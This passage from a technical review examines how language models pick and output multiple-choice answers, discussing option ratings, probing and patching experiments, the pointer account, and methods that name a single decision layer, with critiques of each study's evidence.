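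The rock-paper-scissors example is weaker than it looks, because the model could give the first hand a fixed middle rating and then rate the second above or below it, depending on which wins. The highest rating would still mark the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues describe a similar scheme that one Chinchilla head may use. In this scheme, the head's attention to a label grows with the number of wrong options before it and drops to zero once the correct option has appeared. If C is correct, label C follows two wrong options, label B follows only one, and label D comes after the correct option, so C gets the most attention. No such scheme works when the question comes last, because the model then processes the options before it has the question needed to rate them.

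The post's experiment uses this second case. It compares question-first and options-first prompts in three settings where accuracy was at least 90% with either order: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on school science, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on vocabulary, and the base Llama 3.2 3B on a copying task. For each order, the author listed the heads that together make up 80% of the direct contribution to the correct answer. The two lists were nearly identical, with the same top heads ranked the same way. Since a stored rating cannot work when the options come first, the author infers that the models mainly use something else in both orders.

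This inference is open to doubt because heads with a large direct contribution write the letter at the end of the process. Two different ways of finding the right option could therefore feed the same letter-writing heads, just as the content gatherer in Chinchilla works through later heads. The post acknowledges this possibility.

The choice of test cases also favours the conclusion. Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders leaves only cases in which the model has some method that works without a stored rating. The post says that accuracy usually falls by a fairly small amount when the options come first, but it fell sharply in some of the excluded cases. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one type of question, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on another. A model that relied on stored ratings would show such a drop, although an unfamiliar prompt format could also cause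 it.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, provides evidence for a stored rating. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. They broke the model's internal vectors down into features, which are directions that they can label by the kind of text that activates them, and calculated how much each pair of features contributed to a head's attention. The heads that attended to option B responded to "correct answer" features on its tokens. Part of this response was constant, and features that signal a multiple-choice question made it stronger. When the researchers weakened the correct answer features on B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. This is a causal test, but it covers only one prompt, in which the question came before the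 options.

Sun and colleagues found something similar in the same family of models that the post examined. They approximated the score that decides how much the head attends to option $j$ by a product of three numbers:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q^\top r_q)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^\top r_j)$$

Here $r_q$ is the vector at the answer position, $r_j$ is the vector at the end of the option, $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions. The first two factors are the same for every option and positive in the tested prompts, so only the third affects the ranking. This third factor works like a rating stored with each option. Raising one option's rating in the head's keys made all four model families more likely to pick that option. A persuasive passage can shift the rating towards a wrong answer, so the rating tracks the option the model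 is about to choose, whether or not that option is correct.

The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Lieberum and colleagues' four-term analysis is evidence against the model marking the correct answer at its label, while Kamath and Sun found their ratings in the option text and at its end. A model could use such a rating to find the answer, then pass the answer's position in the list to the heads that write the letter. If the options came before the question, the model would need another way to find the answer. Repeating Sun and colleagues' intervention on such prompts would test whether the same head then relies on a match with the question.

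## How the chosen option is tied to its label

A logit-lens reading at the colon of the corn prompt can miss a choice that the model has already made at an earlier position. For example, at layer 14 the vector at the line break after "pink" could already contain the choice of yellow while the vector at the colon contains nothing about it. The model would then seem to choose yellow only at the later layer where an attention head copies the choice to the colon.

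Moving the lens to the line break would not solve the problem, because there it shows what the model predicts next, which is the start of "The correct answer is:". The model may also store the choice as "the first option" rather than as a letter. Wong and colleagues therefore trained linear probes at these earlier positions.

### Probes along the prompt

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Both models answered 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions. The objects' names were removed from the colour questions because a model can recall from its weights that, for example, bananas are yellow. A colour question therefore read "This object is white. What color is this object?" Each prompt listed the options as (A) to (D) and ended in "Answer: (", so the answer position was the opening bracket.

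The researchers trained one probe to predict, from the vector at the line break after an option, whether that option was correct. They used 90% of the science questions for training and the rest for testing. The highest-scoring of the four options counted as the probe's answer. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed high to the end. Without retraining, the probe also picked the right answer to every colour question in the middle and late layers, starting at layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. A probe trained on the colour questions might have learned only to detect a word repeated from the question, which is a less useful clue in science questions.

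The line breaks therefore contain something like the option ratings that Kamath, Sun and their colleagues found. But the paper treats the correct option and the model's own answer as the same target, so the probes provide little evidence about questions that a model gets wrong.

Other probes, trained at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (", predicted which of the four options the model would choose. At the line break, the probes reached high accuracy in the intermediate layers. At the answer tokens, accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply. By then, accuracy at the line break had started to fall, perhaps because attention had already copied the information forward and it was no longer needed there.

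### What happens when the labels are shuffled

In the training prompts, (A) always labels the first option, so a probe that predicts class A could be detecting either that the first option is chosen or that the output will be "A". Its accuracy would be the same either way. To distinguish the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, kept the option texts in their original order, and applied the trained probes unchanged.

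Suppose white is still the first option but the labels now run C, A, D, B, so the correct output is C. A probe that reads the chosen option's position in the list still predicts its first class, while a probe that reads the letter predicts its third. The researchers scored every prediction against both the position and the letter.

| Where the probe reads | Scored by the winner's place | Scored by the letter to output |
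|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | High in the middle layers | Collapses at all layers |
| "Answer: (" | Collapses near the output | Rises late, close to the maximum |

A probe that detected only an option's position would still match its letter about a quarter of the time, because randomly shuffling the four labels leaves any given option's label unchanged one time in four.

In both models, a probe can decode the chosen option's place in the list as soon as the model has processed the last option, but it can decode the letter only close to the answer. A logit lens study that tracks A, B, C and D at the answer position would detect only the letter.

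The probe's collapse at the line break is weaker evidence than its success there. Place and letter always matched during training, so the probe could rely on whichever was easier to read. If it relied on place, it would fail on shuffled letters even if the vector also contained the letter. Training a probe on shuffled prompts, with the letter as its target, would test more fairly whether the letter is absent.

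### Patching the option ratings

To find out whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues patched them. They copied values from an original prompt into an altered one with a different right answer and measured how far the original answer came back:

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $s$ is the logit of the original prompt's answer in each run. This measure, called faithfulness, is 0 if the patch leaves the logit unchanged and 1 if it restores the logit completely.

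The patch at the option line breaks changed the vector only along the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{altered}} + \big(w^\top h_{\text{original}} - w^\top h_{\text{altered}}\big)\, w$$

The researchers altered prompts by swapping either the labels or the texts of the right option and another option. In both cases, they could insert a saved value at the option with the same text or at the option with the same label. The numbers in brackets come from patching the whole vector instead of one direction.

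| What moved | Options matched by | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Text | −0.01 (1.02) | 0.047 (0.760) |
| Labels | Label | 0.870 (0.937) | 0.450 (0.717) |
| Texts | Text | −0.281 (0.702) | −0.003 (0.713) |
| Texts | Label | 0.747 (0.178) | 0.380 (0.910) |

The rating clearly influenced the answer, but only when the researchers matched options by label. Wong and colleagues infer that the vectors at the line breaks combine detailed information about the content with a small component tied to the label. This inference complicates the idea that models first choose among the texts and only later deal with the labels.

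A simpler explanation is that the rating isn't tied to any label. Suppose the original prompt has "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and the altered prompt has "(B) white" and "(A) grey". Matching by text copies white's rating onto white. White is the right answer in both prompts, so its rating and the output hardly change. Matching by label copies white's high rating onto grey, which is now option A, and grey's low rating onto white. The model then prefers grey and outputs A. The same reasoning applies when the texts move. Under this explanation, scores should be near zero for matching by text and high for matching by label, which is roughly what the table shows, apart from Llama's −0.281.

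The whole-vector results are better evidence about labels. In the first row, the saved vector and the one it replaces come from the same text in the same place, and the prompts differ only in their labels. Yet the patch fully restored the original answer in Llama and restored most of it in Qwen. The vector at the end of "(A) white" must therefore encode that this option's label is A, and the model uses that information even though the altered prompt labels the option B. Each option may thus be linked to its own label by the end of its line, and the later step would fetch the chosen option's label. This is consistent with the attention head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, which copies an option's identity from its line break.

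When the texts were moved and the options were matched by label, replacing Llama's entire vector had a much smaller effect (0.178) than replacing a single direction in it (0.747). This result is hard to explain, but Wong and colleagues suggest that the full replacement conflicts with the surrounding context.

### The winner signal and the answer

The researchers also patched only the signal that the four-way probe reads, which takes up a few dimensions of the vector. This had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply at the final "(", where faithfulness exceeded 1, meaning that the original answer's logit ended up higher than in the original run.

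A probe can therefore decode the winner at the last line break, but changing that signal there does not change the answer. The model might compute a winner at the line break and not use it. Heads at the bracket might instead compare the ratings at all four line breaks, and patching the last one would leave those ratings mostly intact. Or the model might use the early winner in a form that the probe's few dimensions miss. Wong and colleagues accept that the early signal alone does not determine the output, but they still describe the models as committing to a winner before the request for an answer, a claim the patching results don't establish.

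*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) gives broader evidence that the vectors at the options matter. When a passage needed for the answer came after the options, replacing the option vectors with those from a run in which the passage came first raised accuracy by 6.0 points. But a model doesn't have to select an answer at the options, since some models in *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* answered well when the question came last. That paper also identifies heads that attend to the correct option's line break and others that attend to its label. Both kinds could help retrieve the letter once the model has processed the question.

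### The pointer account

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had already tested an explicit version of the two steps. In this pointer account, the model works out the winning option's place in the list, $p$, and then looks up the label at that place:

$$p = f(\text{prompt}), \qquad \hat{y} = o_p$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_4$ are the labels in the order the prompt lists them. If the model chooses the third option, $p$ is 3 and it outputs the third label. The account does not specify $f$, so it is compatible with both stored ratings and a match against the question.

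The benchmark's test requires two prompts in which the pointer and the letter lead to different outputs. Suppose the corn prompt lists yellow first, with the label A. A second prompt lists yellow third and uses random letters as labels, with K for yellow. If a patch from the second prompt into the corn prompt transfers only the pointer, the model should output C, the corn prompt's third label. If the patch transfers the finished letter, the model should output K. If it transfers nothing relevant, the output stays A.

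Mueller and colleagues ran this test at every layer, at both the last token and the correct option's label. They patched either the whole vector or a 16-dimensional subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the subspace so that swapping it produces the predicted outputs. They used only prompts that the models answered correctly. The scores below show how often the pointer patch gave the predicted output at the best layer.

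| Model | Questions | Whole vector | Trained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Colours | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Colours | 68% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colours | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC-Easy | 74% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 72% | 84% |

These scores average over three kinds of prompt pair: those where only the right answer's place changes, those where only the letters change, and those where both change. Only the third kind separates the pointer from the letter. When only the letters change, the pointer stays the same, so a patch that does nothing scores 100%. If the three kinds count equally, an average of 93% means the score on the third kind is at least 79%, but with an average of 68% it could be as low as 4%. The trained subspaces therefore support the pointer account well on the colour questions and less firmly on ARC-Easy, where Llama's average of 84%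 means its score on the third kind could be as low as 52%.

Using DAS, Mueller and colleagues found the pointer in Gemma's middle layers, first at the correct option's label and then at the last token. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that the chosen option's position is available earlier in the prompt, although Mueller and colleagues did not search the line breaks.

Later work on the same benchmark did more to improve methods for locating the pointer than to test the account itself. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, looked for parts of Gemma 2 2B whose patching effects matched those that the account predicts. Without training a subspace, they came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS. They warn that high accuracy on the tested pairs does not by itself prove that the model carries out the proposed steps. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*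 (2025), methods that used nonlinear functions in training did substantially better at locating variables like the pointer. A more flexible method can also perform more of the computation itself, so a high score is less informative about how the model stores the pointer.

### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) found that position works less well as a pointer in long lists. They gave nine models (2 to 72 billion parameters) prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", with up to 20 pairs. They then replaced the last token's vector with one from a prompt designed so that each way of finding the answer would lead to a different name or food.

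To retrieve "Ann" from a list whose second pair is "Ann" and "pie", a language model could use the pair's position (the positional method), the associated word "pie" (the lexical method) or a direct pointer to "Ann" (the reflexive method). In lists of 20 pairs, position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers fell close to the indicated position, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise. A model of the process that combined all three methods predicted the next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

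Earlier studies found that position works well with two or three pairs, so it probably also works for questions with four options. With ten or more options, the pointer account may have to include the other methods too.

Each label comes before its text, so the vector at "A" cannot contain "yellow". The argument of Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore implies that a model can't find the label just by searching the label tokens for one associated with "yellow". It needs a position or a direct pointer, unless it reads the label from the end of the line, where both the label and the text are available.

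### Labels that the model does not expect

In the pointer account, the model looks up the label in the prompt. But the third option is labeled C in most multiple-choice questions, so a model could instead learn to turn "third" directly into C. In the corn example, an output of C after the pointer patch would be consistent with either mechanism.

Unusual labels help to separate the choice of an option from its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X and applied the logit lens at the answer position. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although the prompt used only Q, Z, R and X as labels, including in its three worked examples. They then switched abruptly to the real labels, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Another set of random letters, O, E, B and P, produced the same kind of late switch. With the numbers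 1 to 4, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible, perhaps because numbered options are common in the training text.

Patching provides evidence that Olmo represents an answer's position separately from its label. When the researchers kept the right answer in the same position and patched from a prompt labelled A to D into one labelled 1 to 4, the important layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 the label at that position. This is close to the pointer account, but a pure lookup would not explain why the model promotes letters that are missing from the prompt. Olmo and Qwen apparently also have a learned tendency to answer with A to D, which the labels in the prompt must override.

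Models may differ in how strongly they tie places in the list to particular letters. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, the pattern of the vectors at the label tokens changed substantially in Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the pattern depended more on the order of the list.

A researcher who tracks only Q, Z, R and X would misread the layers before the switch. Suppose the second option is right, so that the correct label is Z, and the lens gives these invented probabilities:

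| Tokens | Layer 27 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.02, 0.30, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Q, Z, R, X | 0.01 each | 0.03, 0.80, 0.02, 0.02 |
| All other tokens | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The option mass rises from 0.04 to 0.87, and the four labels are tied until Z takes the lead at layer 29. At layer 27, B already has 30% of the probability. B is the usual letter for the second option, but it is not a label in this prompt, so it counts as a non-option token. The researcher would wrongly conclude that at layer 27 the model had neither started to promote answer letters nor favoured an option. A rise in B would even look like a move away from answering.

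Which of the absent letters A to D is most probable at layer 27 indicates whether the model has already chosen an option. If B is most probable when the second option is right and C when the third is, the lens already shows the answer's position, but with the wrong letters. If A is most probable on every question, the lens shows only a tendency to answer with a letter. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can track A to D alongside the real labels and add up the probabilities by position, so that B and Z both count towards the second option. The same check would be useful for other unusual labels, such as the Roman numerals that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tried.

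## Methods that name a single decision layer, and what they found

Several research groups have reduced these layer-by-layer readings to one number, the layer at which a model's answer settles. Such a number would make models easy to compare and help estimate how many of the later layers a model could do without. Researchers have used three main rules to find it, which do not all measure the same thing.

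### Three rules

The oldest rule looks for saturation, the layer after which the top token no longer changes. A researcher finds the top token of the whole vocabulary, $t_\ell$, at every layer. She then works backwards from the last layer $L$ for as long as the token stays the same:

$$\ell_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\ell : t_{\ell'} = t_L \ \text{for all}\ \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

Geva and colleagues introduced this rule in 2022, and *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended it to tokens ranked second and lower.

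Gupta and colleagues work forwards instead. Their rule picks the earliest layer at which the top $k$ tokens are exactly the $k$ option labels, in any order:

$$\ell_{\text{trans}} = \min\{\ell : R_\ell(o) \le k \ \text{for every}\ o \in O\}$$

On MMLU, the letters A to D must fill the first four places, and on the sentiment task "positive" and "negative" must fill the first two. It doesn't matter which label ranks first.

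The Hard Decision Layer (HDL) of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal requires a whole set of questions. It is the layer at which the average option rank of the model's final answers, $\bar r_\ell$, falls most:

$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\ell}\ \big[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\big]$$

The formula printed in the paper reverses the two terms, so it would pick the layer where the rank worsens most. This must be a slip, because the text describes the largest improvement and the reported ranks match that description.

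Across the four layers of the five-token example, the saturation rule names layer 24, where B first ranks above "The". Gupta's rule also names layer 24, because all four labels rank above "The" there. The HDL rule names layer 18, where B moves from second to first among the labels.

### Saturation in GPT-2 XL

Lioubashevski and colleagues wanted to know what a model does after its top token has settled. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL at 60,000 positions in 100 news articles and found the layer after which each of the top five places stopped changing. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46. On average, higher places settled earlier, although place and order of settling agreed only moderately.

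Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, first determining the top token, then the second, and so on. A simple classifier identified which of five tasks the model was on from its internal vector with 91.4% accuracy, where chance is 20%. An untrained copy of GPT-2 XL, with random weights, also tended to determine its top four tokens in order, and the classifier reached 86.1% on this copy, where chance was 33.3%. They conclude that the order comes from the transformer architecture.

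A simpler explanation for the order is that tokens near the top have larger leads over the next token. If the logits had an exponential upper tail, for example, the expected gap between places $k$ and $k+1$ would be proportional to $1/k$. Small updates from later layers would then reorder the lower places more often than the first, whether or not the model had learned anything. Even if this explanation is wrong, the untrained copy also settles in order, so the order is not evidence of a learned decision.

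Lioubashevski and colleagues also tried to move the saturation layer. They took two positions in the same text where the model predicted the same word, such as "artist", but settled on it at different layers, such as 25 and 40. When they copied the first position's vector after layer 25 into the second position, the second usually settled straight away. Vectors from before layer 25 almost never had this effect. They compare this to flipping a switch. However, the vector from layer 25 already decoded to "artist" and kept doing so in every later layer of its original run, so the result is close to what the definition of saturation implies.

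Their analysis includes only positions where the top token settled within the first 85% of the layers, so that enough layers remained to study. It would exclude the "toy" example.

### How well the label rule predicts patching

Gupta and colleagues write in their main text that the layer their rule picks matches the result of their patching test "very nicely". In the appendix, they make an exception for Llama 3 8B, where the rule picks too late a layer because tokens outside the option set stay near the top. Llama 3 is the newest of the four models, so the rule's failure there is more worrying for anyone who wants to use it on current models. The researchers also judged the match from graphs of averages and gave no measure of the error.

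Where the rule works, it marks the start of the competition between the labels, but the HDL is supposed to mark the end.

### The Hard Decision Layer study

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 2B. They drew 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (science questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). When a question had more than four options, they kept the correct one and a random selection of the others. The prompt told the model to output only the letter and ended with "The correct option is: (", so the answer position was the opening bracket.

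The last column of the table gives the average option rank of the model's final answer, first at the layer before the HDL and then at the HDL.

| Model | Dataset | HDL | Accuracy before | Accuracy at HDL | Final accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (36 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42 → 1.01 |
| | QASC | 25 | 31% | 70% | 72% | 2.31 → 1.04 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 25 | 23% | 58% | 61% | 2.52 → 1.09 |
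| | SuperGPQA | 25 | 24% | 40% | 41% | 2.22 → 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| | QASC | 18 | 28% | 59% | 74% | 2.35 → 1.42 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 18 | 25% | 45% | 59% | 2.72 → 1.97 |
| | SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% | 2.11 → 1.58 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97 → 1.36 |
| | QASC | 20 | 38% | 56% | 62% | 1.86 → 1.32 |
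| | MMLU-Pro | 20 | 30% | 46% | 49% | 2.09 → 1.35 |
| | SuperGPQA | 20 | 27% | 33% | 37% | 2.08 → 1.50 |
| Granite 3.3 2B (40 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45 → 1.73 |
| | QASC | 32 | 27% | 51% | 67% | 2.41 → 1.56 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 32 | 32% | 45% | 47% | 2.54 → 1.90 |
| | SuperGPQA | 33 | 27% | 36% | 41% | 2.12 → 1.74 |

The captions are inconsistent about what the first two accuracy figures measure. The caption for the main results describes them as averages over all the layers before the HDL and over all the layers from the HDL onwards. The captions for the tests with different numbers of options and different labels describe them as accuracies at the single layer before the HDL and at the HDL itself. Both sets of tables give the same numbers for the standard QASC questions, so one description must be wrong. If the figures are averages, Llama's 59% on QASC is the average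 over layers 18 to 32, and its accuracy at layer 18 could be different.

The paper describes the ranks as single-layer values, so interpreting them does not depend on how one reads the captions. Because every rank is a whole number from 1 to 4, the average and standard deviation together limit how many questions can have rank 1. On CommonsenseQA, the change was abrupt: Qwen's final answer ranked first on at most 34 of the 100 questions at layer 24 and on 99 at layer 25.

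Llama is a weaker example of a model committing to its answer at the HDL, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe it. By the same calculation, its final answer ranked first at layer 18 on only 63 to 65 of the QASC questions and 39 to 53 of the MMLU-Pro questions. On the rest, roughly a third of the QASC questions and about half of the MMLU-Pro ones, Llama went on to choose a different label.

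Accuracy was also sometimes well above chance before the HDL, contrary to what they suggest. Mistral had already reached 45% on CommonsenseQA and 38% on QASC, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The jump at the HDL was larger than the later gain in all 16 rows, but sometimes by only a few points. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama gained 20 points at the HDL and another 14 in later layers.

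### Whether the layer is fixed

The HDL was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 18 to 23 for Llama and from 32 to 33 for Granite. Granite's shift is trivial, but Llama's is five layers out of 32, so the claim that every model has one fixed layer is too strong. SuperGPQA was the hardest dataset, and Llama's final accuracy of 32% was not clearly better than guessing, so the rule may be locating the layer where a guess emerges.

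Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that a layer that stays the same across datasets is unlikely to store the knowledge for any one of them, and they think it has a role in answering multiple-choice questions in general. They support this with SuperGPQA, which came out after Llama and Mistral had finished training, so neither model could have memorised it. On that dataset, Mistral's layer stayed the same but Llama's changed, which weakens this part of the argument a little.

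Sun and colleagues found an attention head in layer 17 of the closely related Llama 3 8B that copies the chosen option's identity to the answer position. If they counted layers from zero, this would be the same layer as Llama's usual HDL, and the head would fit with the HDL having a general role. The HDL study did not examine individual heads, so the link between the two is a guess.

To test whether training moves the layer, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama separately on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The HDL stayed the same in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 23 to layer 18, which brought it into line with the other datasets, although the paper reports no shift.

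They conclude that the HDL is a property of the architecture and not a result of training. One round of LoRA can't establish this, because it starts from a model whose layers have already specialised. Curth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on their family-relationship stories, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. Words for relatives became decodable at about the same depth as before with LoRA on the attention weights, but much earlier with full fine-tuning, especially in the larger models. The fully fine-tuned models also lost their general language ability. Training can therefore change the depth at which answers appear, at least when it updates all the weights.

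Changing the number of options or the label style did not change which layer was the HDL in either Qwen or Llama. Each cell below gives accuracy before the HDL, at the HDL and at the final layer, on versions of the QASC questions.

| Version | Qwen3 4B (HDL 25) | Llama 3.1 8B (HDL 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, A to D | 31%, 70%, 72% | 28%, 59%, 74% |
| Three options | 32%, 78%, 77% | 34%, 62%, 78% |
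| Five options | 22%, 64%, 64% | 24%, 55%, 70% |
| Labels 1 to 4 | 31%, 73%, 75% | 43%, 68%, 71% |
| Labels i to iv | 27%, 57%, 77% | 42%, 56%, 73% |

With three or five options, accuracy before the HDL was close to chance (33% and 20%). Changing the labels affected the shape of the accuracy curve more. With Roman numerals, Qwen gained 30 points at layer 25 and another 20 afterwards, instead of making nearly all of its gain at one layer. It still finished with 77%, slightly above its score with letters. The researchers suggest that training data contain more questions with letters and ordinary numbers.

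They also report that accuracy jumps most steeply with ordinary numbers, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama, whose accuracy jumped 25 points with numbers and 31 with letters. With number labels, Llama's accuracy was already 43% before the HDL, so part of the sorting must have happened earlier.

The paper also suggests that larger models decide earlier. The usual HDL lies 56% of the way through the layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 63% in the 7-billion Mistral, 69% in the 4-billion Qwen and 80% in the 2-billion Granite. Four models would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. These models also come from four different developers, and the smaller ones have more layers (40 in Granite, 32 in Llama), so the trend could reflect either of these differences rather than size. Curth and colleagues found that the depth at which answers become decodable varied between model families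 but was fairly consistent within them, which suggests that family matters more than size.

### Skipping the later layers

If a model has made its choice by the HDL, the remaining layers might be unnecessary. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal claim that removing them would not reduce performance on multiple-choice questions, and that Llama could lose up to 43.75% of its layers (14 of 32) and keep competitive accuracy. If their accuracy figures are those of the HDL itself, how much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the model.

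If Qwen stopped at layer 25, it would save 11 of its 36 layers and lose at most three percentage points on any dataset. Mistral would save 12 of 32 layers and lose three to eight points. Granite would save only seven or eight of 40 layers and lose two to 16 points. Llama offers the largest saving but would lose 15 points on QASC, 14 on MMLU-Pro and 17 on CommonsenseQA. It would gain nine points on SuperGPQA by stopping at layer 23, but with 100 questions this could easily be noise.

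Fine-tuning makes Llama's accuracy depend more on its later layers. Training on CommonsenseQA raised its final accuracy from 80% to 86% but lowered its accuracy at layer 18 from 63% to 60%. On MMLU-Pro, final accuracy rose from 59% to 65%, while accuracy at layer 18 fell from 45% to 40%. Cutting the fine-tuned Llama at layer 18 would lower its accuracy by about 25 points on either dataset. In Qwen, however, most of the improvement already appeared at the HDL.

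All these losses apply only when the answer is chosen by comparing the labels' logits. A shortened model that had to write its own answer might do much worse. Singh and colleagues found that the top token in Llama 3 8B's whole vocabulary was almost never the correct letter before about layer 22. A similar model cut at layer 18 would often produce an ordinary word, even on questions where it ranked the four letters correctly. According to the HDL study, the final layers also become essential when the prompt format changes.

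An alternative, called early exit, is to decide for each token at which layer to stop. Lioubashevski and colleagues used their classifier to stop GPT-2 XL as soon as the top token seemed to have settled. The model then predicted the next word correctly 40.0% of the time, with a speed-up of 1.185. They compared this with two competing methods. Stopping when the top two probabilities were far enough apart gave 35.9% accuracy and a speed-up of 1.126. Stopping when the internal vector hardly changed between layers gave 37.5% accuracy and almost no speed-up.

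Hu estimated how much early exit could save in newer models. In the five models he studied that use all their parameters for every token, the layers above the average settling point hold between 7% and 24% of the parameters. These figures are upper limits on the savings, since they assume the method always detects when a token has settled.

### Whether harder questions take more layers

The HDL is one number for a whole dataset, so it can stay the same even if the model settles on its answers at different depths for different questions. Llama's ranks suggest that this happens, because its final answer was ahead at layer 18 on some questions and took the lead later on others. Measuring this variation directly requires identifying a layer for each question.

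In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) made such measurements with the tuned lens on five models, including Llama 3 8B and two Mistral models, and 11 datasets, including QASC and CommonsenseQA. They used a version of the saturation rule and treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model was uncertain. In every model, the probability of the eventual answer rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though after the rise it was lower for wrong answers. This supports the idea that each model has a narrow range of layers in which one label becomes more probable than the others.

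Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than right ones. Kim and colleagues calculated the correlation between giving a wrong answer and the settling layer for each combination of model and dataset, counting some datasets in more than one version. They report that 80% of the correlations were below 0.3 and 97% were positive, but their table gives 58 of 85 (68%) and 81 of 85 (95%). The highest correlation was 0.484, for a Mistral model on school science questions. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the settling layer, so the settling layer is a poor predictor of whether the model was right.

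In two of the five models, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model scored well. Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may adapt their use of layers to uncertainty, but the two largest models showed no significant trend. A model's mistakes on an easy dataset may also be mostly close calls, which would settle late even if the model did not adapt its use of layers.

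A wrong answer is an imperfect sign of difficulty, since a model can be confidently wrong. Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more directly by varying how many family relationships in a story a model had to combine, from two to ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and the 7-billion versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, both accuracy and the total probability of words for relatives began to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories. Most of the smaller models showed little difference between easier and harder stories. Accuracy rose clearly later on harder stories in GPT-2 and Pythia models that were fully fine-tuned on the task, but not in the LoRA versions.

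According to Curth and colleagues, earlier work by Csordás, Manning and Potts and by Yi Hu, Zhou and Zhang did not find that models use more of their depth on harder problems. Curth and colleagues attribute this to looser definitions of difficulty and to measurements averaged over many answer tokens. Their own measurements are the better test because they cover a single token and a task whose difficulty the team set itself.

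Settling depth varies more widely in free text. Using the saturation rule, Hu found that the share of tokens settling in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in the base Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The share was above half in every model except Llama. Lioubashevski and colleagues' 85% cut-off would therefore exclude many of the tokens that newer models produce. Llama's low figure may be partly due to repetition. Without a chat format, it sometimes fell into a loop, which makes the next token easy to predict, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones.

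Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also looked at Qwen3 4B's free-text solutions to mathematical word problems. The top token again seemed to settle near layer 25, but the pattern was less distinct, and they call for more work on it.

A roughly fixed layer for answer letters is compatible with a variable depth for family relationships. In Curth's stories, the model had to work out the relationship and produce it as a word, so a delay in the reasoning could show up directly in the reading. In a multiple-choice question, much of the computation may happen at the option tokens. Wong and colleagues could decode the winning option's place in the list from the end of the list, before the answer position. A harder question could delay that step by several layers without delaying the letter, as long as the choice was made before the attention heads at the answer position retrieved it.

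## How these methods can name the wrong layer

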